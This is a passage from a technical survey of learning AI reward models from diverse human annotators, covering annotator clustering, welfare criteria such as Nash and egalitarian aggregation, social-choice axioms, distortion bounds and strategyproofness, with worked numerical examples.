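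In a second test, simulated users each answered 32 opinion questions according to poll results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model. The evaluation gave EM-DPO an advantage because it used each country's test data to select the best of EM-DPO's several models for that country.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version of EM. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one under which that person's choices are most likely. It then refits each model to its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the fit converges. The objective is essentially the same as in Park and colleagues' clustering, except that the whole reward model changes, not just the head. The resulting group rewards are then used to maximise the value of the worst-off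 group.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove limits on what a single reward can achieve for a divided population, but give no guarantee for the step that groups annotators. In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two equally large groups with different instructions. After four rounds, the method had placed every annotator in the right group on all three datasets. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the number of groups and everyone within a group followed the same instructions.

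### How wrong assignments affect the bounds

The chance of a wrong assignment depends mainly on how many informative comparisons a person makes. Suppose two groups have known reward gaps of +1 and −1 on every pair. Assigning each person to the likelier group is wrong for 12% of people after five comparisons and 2.7% after 15. If the groups disagree on only one pair in five and agree on the rest, the same accuracy takes five times as many comparisons. Recruiting more people can improve the estimated group rewards, but it does not make any individual easier to classify.

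Assigning annotators to the wrong cluster makes the estimate worse for everyone in that cluster. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is +2 in the first cluster and −2 in the second, and 10% of the people assigned to the first belong in the second. The first cluster then chooses the first response 80% of the time, so the fitted gap is 1.4. This understates the preference of the correctly assigned members, and for the others it has the wrong sign and is off by 3.4. As the cluster grows, the estimate converges to 1.4, for the same reason that the pooled fit does not converge to the average reward.

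This undermines any later bound that treats a cluster as a single annotator. As data accumulate, the confidence set used to choose a pessimistic policy shrinks around 1.4 and eventually excludes both 2 and −2, so the policy's guarantee fails for everyone in the cluster. Theorem 3.4 avoids this problem because it does not assume the grouping is correct. It measures the discrepancy within whatever clusters the algorithm returns, so wrong assignments increase D.

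Pooling annotators with different preferences can harm small groups most. When Chakraborty and colleagues fitted one reward to two simulated groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A cluster that absorbs a minority would have the same effect. An objective that protects the worst-off group cannot correct this, because the minority no longer has its own reward to include in the comparison.

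## From estimated rewards to one policy under a welfare criterion

Many developers have to give everyone the same policy, even if they have estimated each annotator's reward separately. To choose it, they need a welfare criterion that turns the annotators' values into one number. Zhong and colleagues prove the same error rate for three common criteria. But two of them depend on the zero point of each annotator's rewards, which comparisons do not determine.

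### Three criteria from one family

Let Vₘ(π) be annotator m's value under policy π, meaning the average reward that the policy's responses give that annotator. For positive values v₁, …, v_M, the isoelastic family of welfare criteria is

W_α(v) = ( (1/M) ∑ₘ vₘ^α )^(1/α), with α ≤ 1 and α ≠ 0.

At α = 1 this is the average (the utilitarian criterion). It approaches the geometric mean (the Nash criterion) as α approaches 0, and the minimum (the egalitarian criterion) as α falls towards −∞. A small gain for annotator m raises welfare in proportion to vₘ^(α−1). A small gain for an annotator with half the value of another thus counts the same as an equal gain for the other under the utilitarian criterion, and twice as much under the Nash criterion. Under the egalitarian criterion, only gains for the worst-off annotator count.

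Zhong and colleagues recall a welfare economics result that six standard axioms lead to this family. Within the family, only the utilitarian criterion's choice is unaffected by adding a constant to a single annotator's values, and only the Nash criterion's choice is unaffected by multiplying a single annotator's values by a positive number.

### Worst-case welfare

The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues starts from the joint fit in a shared subspace. Around each estimate θ̂ₘ it places a confidence set, which contains every parameter vector of length at most B whose distance from θ̂ₘ in the covariance norm is at most

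Γ = K √( ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) ) / n ).

This is the error bound for the joint fit, with a constant K that the analyst must choose. The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest welfare it would produce under any combination of parameter vectors from these sets, and selects the policy with the highest score.

Finding the worst combination is easier than it sounds. Each annotator has a separate confidence set, and a lower value for one annotator never raises welfare, so the worst case gives every annotator their own lowest plausible value at once. Apart from the cap on length, that value is the estimated one minus

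Γ ‖Σₘ^(−1/2) E[φ(s,π(s))]‖.

Suppose a policy has an estimated value of 3 for each of two annotators. The penalty is 0.2 for the first annotator and 1.5 for the second, who rarely judged responses of that kind. The policy's pessimistic Nash welfare is √(2.8 × 1.5) ≈ 2.05. A policy with an estimated value of 2.5 and a penalty of 0.2 for both annotators scores 2.3, so the algorithm ranks it higher.

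Geometric means require positive values, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant c₀ > BL to every reward, where BL is the largest possible absolute value of the inner product ⟨θ,φ⟩.

### From individual errors to a loss of welfare

Let J be the true welfare, Ĵ the pessimistic welfare, π⋆ the policy that maximises J, and π̂ the policy the algorithm selects. The bound on the welfare loss follows in four steps.

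1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every annotator's true parameter vector lies in that annotator's confidence set.
2. As with one annotator, only errors in the value of the best policy then matter, so the loss J(π⋆) − J(π̂) is at most J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆).
3. For each annotator, the true and worst-case parameter vectors are both within Γ of the estimate, so they are at most 2Γ apart. The two values of π⋆ therefore differ by at most 2ΓΛ, where the coverage coefficient Λ is the largest of the M numbers ‖Σₘ^(−1/2) E[φ(s,π⋆(s))]‖.
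4. If no annotator's value changes by more than 2ΓΛ, neither the average nor the minimum changes by more than 2ΓΛ. The geometric mean can change more, but by at most 2ΓΛ times the ratio of the largest possible value to the smallest.

For all three criteria, the suboptimality is therefore at most of order

Λ √( ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) ) / n ).

The rates agree because none of the criteria greatly magnifies an error in an individual's value. For the Nash criterion, this depends on c₀, because the ratio in step 4 is at most (c₀ + BL)/(c₀ − BL). This bound is very large when c₀ is just above BL.

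However, the three problems may not be equally hard, even though their upper bounds are equal. A utilitarian policy depends only on the average reward, and independent errors in individual rewards partly cancel in an average. If 1,000 estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.006. The pessimistic algorithm instead uses the lowest plausible value for every annotator at the same time. The bound also uses the coverage coefficient of the least well covered annotator, who contributes only 1/M of the average. A method designed for the utilitarian criterion could probably do much better. The lower bound does not rule this out, because its construction gives all annotators identical comparisons, so their errors cannot cancel.

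### Approximate Pareto efficiency

A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Zhong and colleagues call a policy τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other deterministic policy leaves everyone at least as well off while multiplying someone's value by 1 + τ or more. They prove that the pessimistic Nash policy has this property with τ at most of order

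M Λ √( ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) ) / n ).

The extra factor M comes from the M-th root in the geometric mean. Multiplying one annotator's value by 1 + τ multiplies Nash welfare by only (1 + τ)^(1/M), or about 1 + τ/M, so a small shortfall in welfare can leave room for a large gain for one person. If welfare is 1% below its maximum and there are 24 annotators, a different policy could raise one annotator's value by up to 27% without harming anyone else. With 1,000 annotators, the same shortfall alone would allow that value to grow by a factor of about 23,000. No value can grow that much, because all values lie between c₀ − BL and c₀ + BL, so the guarantee is uninformative in that case. To keep τ fixed when the number of annotators doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons.

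The utilitarian criterion has a similar weakness, because a gain for one person raises the average by only 1/M of that gain. Maximising the minimum does not ensure Pareto efficiency even when the rewards are known exactly, because a policy that gives two people 0.4 each ties with one that gives them 0.4 and 0.9.

### Where is zero?

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it cannot reveal c₀. Suppose policy a gives two annotators values of 1 and 0.1, while policy b gives each of them 0.4. Nash welfare is 0.32 for a and 0.40 for b, so the Nash criterion selects b. Adding 1 to every value would not change any annotator's choices, but it would raise the welfare of a to 1.48 and that of b to 1.40, so the criterion would select a.

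For large c₀, Nash welfare is approximately

c₀ + (average value) − (variance of the values)/(2c₀).

Raising c₀ therefore shrinks the penalty for inequality and moves the Nash criterion toward the utilitarian one. It also lowers the ratio (c₀ + BL)/(c₀ − BL) in the error bound, so the guarantee is tightest when the criterion gives the least weight to inequality. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of c₀ may lead to different policies, and state their guarantees for a fixed value.

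Adding different constants to different people's rewards can change the egalitarian choice, though adding the same constant to everyone's does not. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) note in *SharedRep-RLHF* that comparisons determine each group's reward only up to a group-specific constant. They rely on the linear form of the reward to make groups comparable. The linear form fixes the constants, but their values depend on an arbitrary choice of origin for the features.

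For example, suppose one feature measures formality from 0 to 1, and two annotators have parameters of 1 and −1. A response with formality f gives them rewards of f and −f, so f = 0 is optimal under the egalitarian criterion. Subtracting 1 from the feature, so that it runs from −1 to 0, leaves all feature differences and choice probabilities unchanged. But the rewards become f − 1 and 1 − f, and the egalitarian optimum moves to f = 1, the most formal response. The optimum under the Nash criterion with c₀ = 2 also moves from f = 0 to f = 1. Under the utilitarian criterion, all responses tie both before and after the shift, because the two rewards average to zero.

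One remedy is to measure each annotator's value relative to a reference policy, such as the starting model. Any constant then cancels, and comparisons can in principle determine the rest. Zhong and colleagues mention a version of this, Nash bargaining, which maximises the geometric mean of everyone's gains over a baseline. The choice of baseline still matters, but the baseline has a clear meaning as the outcome if the annotators fail to agree.

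Nash bargaining requires a policy that makes every annotator better off than the baseline. In the formality example, no such policy exists because any change that helps one annotator hurts the other. Even when such a policy exists, one annotator's gain may be close to zero, which makes the ratio in step 4 very large. The theorem for the Nash criterion therefore carries over only if we assume that every annotator gains by some minimum amount.

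### Strength of preference and consistency of choice

The size of a fitted reward is also ambiguous. Someone who chooses the better response 88% of the time has a fitted reward gap of 2, while someone who does so 62% of the time has a gap of 0.5. The second person may care less about the difference, or may care just as much but judge less carefully. These explanations are indistinguishable under the Bradley–Terry model, because the choice probability depends only on the product of preference strength and consistency. In either case, the utilitarian criterion gives the second person's preference a quarter of the weight of the first's.

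In principle, the Nash criterion avoids this problem, because multiplying one person's values by a constant does not change which policy it selects. But adding c₀ removes that advantage, because a change in consistency multiplies only the part of the reward that depends on the response. Suppose c₀ = 1 and, before adding c₀, policy a gives two annotators 0.5 and −0.3, while policy b gives both 0. The products are 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 for a and 1 for b, so the criterion selects a. If the second annotator chose twice as consistently, the −0.3 would become −0.6, the product for a would fall to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the criterion would select b. Nash bargaining restores the advantage, because a change in consistency multiplies the whole gain over the baseline.

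Rescaling every annotator's parameter vector to the same length would remove differences in consistency, but also real differences in how much people care. A nearly indifferent annotator would then have as much influence as one with strong views.

Zhong and colleagues also analyse a method that needs neither a zero nor a scale for the rewards. It averages the annotators' choice probabilities for each pair of responses and looks for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Each annotator has equal weight, however many comparisons they supplied. Strength of preference has little influence, so in the earlier 60/40 example the method chooses the majority's response although the other has the higher average reward. The error bound falls like 1/√n, but it grows with the number of possible responses and the method treats each prompt separately,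 so the method is limited to small, fixed lists of prompts and responses.

### A simulation with 24 annotators

Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash version of their algorithm in a simulation with 24 features, a shared subspace of dimension 3 and 24 annotators in three equal clusters. Each of the three prompts had nine responses. Every cluster had a favourite response that the other two disliked, and a fourth response gave all three a moderate reward. Twenty-one features had no effect on anyone's reward, so only the joint fit could learn to ignore them by combining data across annotators. Half the annotators in each cluster supplied n comparisons and the other half 2n, with n between 150 and 3,000.

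The three baselines were separate fits, a pooled fit that weighted every comparison equally, and a pooled fit that weighted every annotator equally. At all 20 sample sizes, the pessimistic joint method lost less Nash welfare than any baseline. The separate fits improved with more data, but both pooled fits still had a substantial loss. The joint method also produced a policy with higher average and minimum values than the policy from the comparison-weighted pooled fit, although it did not optimise for either.

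The two pooled baselines show little about the effect of unequal participation, because each cluster supplied the same total number of comparisons. The comparison with separate fits also mixes the effects of sharing and pessimism, since the baselines did not use pessimism. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report the estimation error, which isolates the effect of sharing. The table compares this error with what we would expect from the theory. The last two rows show squares of the reported mean errors.

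| Measure of squared error | Separate fits | Joint fit | Separate divided by joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for every annotator, dimension terms only | 24 | 38 | 0.6 |
| Bound for the average annotator, dimension terms only | 24 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| Parameters per annotator | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Simulation, n = 150 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| Simulation, n = 3,000 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 3.6 |

For the joint fit, the theorem's dimension terms are r² + d r² log d / M ≈ 9 + 29 = 38, so the bound wrongly favours separate fits. The discrepancy arises partly because the simulation measures the average error, whereas the theorem bounds the error for every annotator. The bound on the average error correctly favours sharing but still understates the gain. With more data, the gain approaches the factor of 4 predicted by counting parameters, which suggests that the parameter count is the better guide here.

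The conditions favoured the method. The rewards lay exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, the algorithm was given that dimension, and even the smallest n was more than six times the number of features. Zhong and colleagues also checked the constant K against the true parameters. With K = 2.4, the confidence sets contained all 24 true vectors in at least 98% of runs at every sample size. A developer with real annotators could not make this check, and the theorem does not give a value for K.

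In this design, the choice of c₀ can also change the best Nash policy substantially. Any value above about 4.75 would have kept the rewards positive, and Zhong and colleagues used 8.5. With that value, the best Nash policy gives each cluster its favourite response to one of the three prompts, and the clusters' average rewards before adding c₀ are about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58. With c₀ = 50, the best Nash policy would give the first cluster its favourite response to every prompt, and the average rewards would be 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58.

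### Aggregating rewards before choosing a policy

Park and colleagues apply the criterion earlier. They estimate each annotator's reward, combine the estimates into a single reward with a rule that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory, and then train a policy on that reward. They prove a bound on the number of comparisons this requires. Such a bound is possible if small errors in individual rewards cause only small errors in the combined reward, because the individual error bounds then carry over to the policy (step 4 above).

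Combining rewards is equivalent to combining values under the utilitarian criterion, but not under other criteria. Suppose that for every prompt, response A gives two annotators rewards of 1 and 0, response B gives them 0 and 1, and response C gives each 0.3. An egalitarian rule applied to each response scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.3, so the policy always gives the compromise, C. Applied to values, the same rule ranks a policy that gives A for half the prompts and B for the other half above one that always gives C, because the annotators take turns getting the response they prefer and each averages 0.5 instead of 0.3.

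Taking turns can also require randomness. With only one prompt, a deterministic policy has to choose C, whereas a policy that flips a coin between A and B gives each annotator 0.5 on average. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees for the three criteria compare the learned policy only with the best deterministic policy. Language models usually sample their responses, so they may be able to do better than this benchmark.

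Park and colleagues also consider annotators who report a probability for each response instead of choosing one. They show that a suitable rule for combining these probabilities is equivalent to their rule for combining rewards if the probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses.

### Small groups under the max-min objective

The egalitarian criterion is meant to protect the worst-off group, but that group may also have supplied the least data. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward to each group and then maximises

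minₘ Vₘ(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model π_ref. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, in which a majority liked positive film reviews and a minority liked concise ones. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its score came close to the majority's.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, fits all the groups jointly. Each group's parameter vector is a weighted average of r shared vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, as in *PAL*. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's estimate satisfies

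‖θ̂ₘ − θₘ⋆‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB² ).

Here N is the number of comparisons from all groups, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all their feature differences. The bound for a separate fit computes both from the group's own comparisons alone. For a group with 1% of the data, the new bound is a tenth as large. The new bound's norm is also stricter, because it counts errors in directions that only other groups' comparisons cover.

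The bound cannot hold as stated. A group that supplied no comparisons does not appear in the likelihood, so its fitted weights are arbitrary, yet the bound would still imply that its estimated reward is accurate. The 2025 extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* gives the full proof, which mistakenly treats all groups' estimation errors as one common vector when it sums their noise. That step is valid if everyone has the same reward, but not if each group has its own weights. Even if we knew the shared vectors exactly, we would have to estimate each group's weights from its own nₘ comparisons, which leaves an error of order √(r/nₘ).

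Another theorem gives a lower bound on how much better the shared fit performs than separate fits. Its main term is proportional to the minimum reward gap that every permitted reward must produce on at least one prompt. But the permitted rewards include the zero reward, which produces no gaps, so the guaranteed advantage is zero.

The other theorem bounds the number of comparisons needed for a nearly optimal max-min policy. The bound includes a term that grows at least like 1/Δ⁴ as Δ shrinks, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. The proof identifies this group as the one whose own ideal policy, under the same penalty, is the most random. But adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy, so the group with the most random policy may not be the worst off. The developer also doesn't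 need to identify the worst-off group to find a good policy. If two groups are nearly tied, mistaking one for the other changes the minimum very little, and the egalitarian bound of Zhong and colleagues has no term in Δ.

The experiments support sharing better than the theory does. In one task, writing film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. In the other, solving school maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions and detailed steps. The table shows the minority's average score for each policy. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

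| Minority share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped the minority on both tasks when the minority supplied 10% or less of the data. On maths, sharing hurt the minority at 15% and 20%, and the minority's score with sharing tended to fall as it supplied more data. With separate rewards, its maths score dropped sharply between 1% and 5% and then recovered. The reported margins of error for these scores are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

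The gains cannot come from restricting the rewards to a low-dimensional subspace. There were only two groups, and the model had 2 shared vectors for reviews and 16 for maths. Two shared vectors are enough to represent any pair of rewards, since each group can put all its weight on its own vector. The gains must therefore come from the training process, perhaps because the majority's comparisons also improve a layer that the minority's reward depends on. Testing the shared-subspace assumption would require more groups than shared vectors.

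### Computing the policy

In their simulation, Zhong and colleagues could check all 729 deterministic policies. A language model has far too many possible policies to check each one. Standard reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected value of a single reward. It can be used for the utilitarian criterion because the average of the annotators' rewards is itself a reward. The Nash and egalitarian criteria do not reduce to a single fixed reward, because the weight on each annotator depends on the values that the policy produces.

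A natural approach is to alternate between updating the weights and training the policy. Under the Nash criterion, each annotator's weight is proportional to 1/vₘ at the current policy. The developer takes a training step on the weighted average reward, recalculates the values and updates the weights. Under the egalitarian criterion, all the weight goes to the group that is currently worst off, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues train their policies. The weight can jump between groups that are nearly tied for worst off.

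Pessimism adds an inner optimisation problem, because the worst-case parameters change with the policy. Zhong and colleagues suggest handling the confidence sets with Lagrange multipliers, which turn constraints into penalties, and alternating between gradient steps on the policy and on the worst-case parameters. They describe algorithms of this kind as computationally heavy. For developers who want to compare several criteria, they point to *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), which presents a projection method for nonlinear criteria with several objectives or groups. The method reduces the computation needed to optimise again for each new criterion.

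## Axioms, distortion and strategic annotators

Even with unlimited data, a combined reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. It can also lose much of the achievable average reward, or give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Recording which annotator made each comparison can solve the first two problems if each person supplies enough comparisons, but it does not remove the incentive to misreport.

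### When a fitted reward contradicts everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study annotators who each rank a fixed list of responses by their own linear reward, without noise. The developer must choose a single ranking that some linear reward can produce. Ge and colleagues test methods against two conditions from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions:

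- Pareto optimality: if every annotator ranks one response above another, so does the chosen ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, its ranking is the one chosen.

They prove that fitting one linear reward with the Bradley–Terry likelihood or any other standard convex loss violates both conditions. The table gives a numerical example of their construction.

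| Response | Features | Rank for 60% of annotators | Rank for 40% of annotators | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone ranks c′ above c, but for different reasons. The majority, with parameter vector (1, 3), likes the second feature, of which c′ has slightly more. The minority, with (−1, 0), dislikes the first feature, of which c′ has slightly less. (The paper gives the majority's vector as (1, 1), under which c would rank above c′.) Most of the data concern the larger differences between the a, b and c pairs. The fitted reward accounts for these almost entirely through a positive weight on the first feature, which puts c′ below c.

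The problem persists when annotators' choices are noisy. If both parameter vectors were 20 times as long and annotators chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the majority would choose c′ over c 73% of the time and the minority would do so 88% of the time, but the pooled fit would still rank c above c′.

The restriction to linear rewards causes this problem. Ge and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when every response can have any score. Keeping the labels also solves the problem, while still using linear rewards. If every annotator's reward gap between two responses is positive, the average gap is positive too, so averaging accurately estimated parameter vectors never contradicts a unanimous preference. Here the average vector is (0.2, 1.8), which ranks c′ above c by 0.07.

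The average can still violate majority consistency, because a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. A utilitarian would not consider this a defect.

For developers who do want to follow the majority, Ge and colleagues first try penalising a reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair, which satisfies majority consistency. However, they prove that no rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair can satisfy Pareto optimality when the output must be linear, because such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority.

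The proposed rule uses both kinds of information. It gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. It then considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the highest-scoring response possible in first place, then the highest-scoring one possible in second place, and so on. Each step solves small linear programs, so the rule is feasible to compute for lists of moderate length.

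The rule satisfies both conditions. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority does, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. It violates separability, the condition that if two groups separately produce the same ranking, so does their union.

The rule works with incomplete rankings as long as we know which preferences are unanimous. We cannot determine this from anonymous choices, just as we cannot determine the average reward from them. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a parameter vector to each person's comparisons and deriving the rankings from it, which requires labels identifying who made each comparison. The guarantees also cover only the listed responses, although the resulting linear reward scores any response.

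Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and do not try to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) is more practical and gives an algorithm that learns a linear reward from incomplete or cyclic preferences. On synthetic and real data, its rewards violated the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit did, but applying the algorithm efficiently to long lists of responses remains an open problem.

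### How much average reward a method can lose

A ranking can satisfy every unanimous preference and still give people much less than they could have had. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). In the terms used so far, the reward is βu, so β is the largest possible reward gap.

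The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited users. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may achieve only half of the possible average. The main bound is

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D(β) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. It is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β).

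The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. In an example with β = 4, 9.4% of users assign utility 1 to a special response and 0 to all others, while everyone else assigns 0 to the special response and 0.05 to all others. The large group's slight preference exactly offsets the small group's strong one, so every response beats every other 50% of the time. The special response has an average utility of 0.094, compared with 0.045 for the others, but the data would look the same if any other response were the special one. A method can therefore only guess which response is special. With many responses, it will almost always guess wrong and lose a factor of 2.07 in average utility.

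Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Its distortion is exactly D(β), the best possible guarantee, even when the policy must stay close to the starting model. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Because straight lines bound the logistic curve from above and below, this win rate limits how far apart the two policies' average utilities can be.

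For standard RLHF without a constraint on the policy, the argument uses these lines twice, and the upper bound is D(β)². The table shows the share of the best average utility that each bound guarantees.

| Largest reward gap (β) | D(β) | Share guaranteed by Nash learning | Share guaranteed by unconstrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 48% | 23% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 25% | 6% |

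The bound for RLHF may be loose. For large β, Gölz and colleagues show only that RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is roughly twice that of Nash learning.

A constraint on the policy makes RLHF much worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially in β. Suppose β = 8 and there are three responses. 99.8% of users assign utilities of 0.125 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while the other 0.2% assign 1 to b and 0 to the others. Almost everyone chooses c over either alternative, but the few users who favour b make it beat c slightly more often than a does. If comparisons with c are about 3,000 times as common as comparisons between a and b, the fitted reward ranks b above a. Without a constraint this would do no harm, because c has the highest fitted reward. But if the starting model almost never gives c and the policy must stay near it, the policy has to choose between a and b, and it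 picks b, whose average utility is about 60 times lower than a's.

This example relies on a large mismatch between the pairs that users compared and the starting model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the pairs come from the starting model. They show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for every β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

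Adding many copies of c to the list would have the same effect as comparing c very often. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Procaccia and colleagues' reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can make the fit robust to near-copies. But this robustness does not by itself limit distortion.

Gölz and colleagues consider their bound for Nash learning reasonable for a worst case. If a user would choose the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34.

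### Whether labels remove the distortion

The distortion disappears with enough labelled comparisons from each person. Gölz and colleagues observe that many comparisons by one user would reveal that user's utilities up to an additive constant, which doesn't change which policy has the highest average utility. In the 9.4% example, fitting a separate reward for each user would show that a few users care strongly about the special response. A shared subspace reduces the number of comparisons needed from each user.

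But labels help only if the method uses them to measure strength of preference. With two or more comparisons per user, the lower bound D(β) still applies to every method that rarely selects a Condorcet loser, a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. Nash learning and the Borda count are both such methods. A slight change to the 9.4% example makes the special response a Condorcet loser while it still has the highest average utility. A developer who wants to maximise average utility must therefore sometimes choose a Condorcet loser.

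The result also assumes that β is the same for everyone, because even labelled comparisons cannot separate strength of preference from consistency.

### Policies from preferences without rewards

Nash learning needs only the probability that people prefer one response to another, so it works even when no reward explains their choices. Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to labelled offline data with their pessimistic von Neumann winner. For each prompt s and annotator m, they define the preference margin

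N_(s,m)(a,a′) = 2P(m prefers a to a′) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. They estimate these margins from choice frequencies and average them over annotators with equal weight. From each average they subtract an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for pairs that some annotator has rarely compared. Linear programming then finds the randomised policy with the best worst-case margin against any opponent.

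This method can handle majority cycles. If the three margins are equal in the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, choosing each response a third of the time ties with every possible opponent.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no competing policy beats the learned one by a margin of more than

ε = 8A log(4MSA²/δ) √(C/n),

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses to each, and C measures how well the data cover comparisons between the ideal policy's responses and all others. C also grows when some prompts are rare.

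The bound is very loose. With ten equally common prompts, four responses to each and 100 annotators who compare all pairs equally often, C is 60 if the ideal policy always gives the same response to a prompt. With δ = 0.05, each annotator must then make more than 12 million comparisons before ε falls below 1, the largest possible margin, although there are only 60 different pairs to compare. One reason is that the allowance for uncertainty depends on the annotator with the fewest comparisons and does not account for independent errors cancelling in an average.

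A tighter proof would not remove the restriction to small, finite lists, since a comparison provides no information about other prompts or responses. Linear rewards avoid the problem because their features carry information from one response to another.

Zhong and colleagues also show that the policy rarely chooses a response when every annotator likes another response at least as much. The probability of such a choice is at most of order √ε if each annotator's preferences satisfy a transitivity condition.

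They tested the method with one prompt, three responses and two annotators, one of whom supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. As the data grew, the method's shortfall approached zero, but that of a method that pooled all comparisons did not. Labels let the developer give both annotators equal weight. With two Bradley–Terry annotators, equal weighting also gives the utilitarian result, because their average choice probability exceeds one half exactly when their average reward gap is positive. With three or more annotators, the equal-weight and utilitarian results can differ, and the distortion bound limits how much average utility the exact von Neumann winner can lose.

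### How an annotator gains by misreporting

Everything so far assumes that annotators report honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who try to influence the final policy. An annotator may answer as if they had a different parameter vector. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting in this way, whatever the others do.

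The welfare methods in the previous section are not strategyproof. Suppose two annotators have parameter vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the developer must choose between response a with features (½, ½) and response b with features (¾, 0). The annotators' true rewards are ½ and ½ for a, and ¾ and 0 for b, so the utilitarian criterion selects a. If the first annotator answers as if their vector were (1, −1), the apparent rewards become 0 and ½ for a but stay at ¾ and 0 for b, so the criterion selects b. This raises the first annotator's true reward from ½ to ¾. The same misreport also changes the choice from a to b under the Nash criterion if the developer first adds a positive constant to every reward, as Zhong and colleagues do. It does so under the max-min objective if the second annotator's vector is instead (½, ½).

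Kleine Buening and colleagues give another example, in which a single annotator can destroy nearly all the achievable welfare by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. They put the loss at nearly BL, the largest possible reward, but that is the sum over annotators. They define welfare as the average, so the welfare loss is about BL/M.

Under the utilitarian criterion with accurate estimates, one misreport can lower average reward by at most 4BL/M, because parameter vectors have length at most B and the average vector therefore shifts by at most 2B/M. One dishonest annotator among thousands does little harm, but a large coordinated group could do a lot. The egalitarian criterion has no such bound, since one person's report can determine the minimum.

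### The cost of guaranteed honesty

Without further assumptions, strategyproof methods can fall far short of the best average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, every such method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (M − 1)/M on problems where the best average reward is about 1.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a deterministic voting rule that has at least three possible winners and never rewards strategic voting must always follow the same voter. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, but share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and all other responses are worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has an average value of 0.99, while following one annotator gives about 0.01. An extension of the theorem covers randomised rules.

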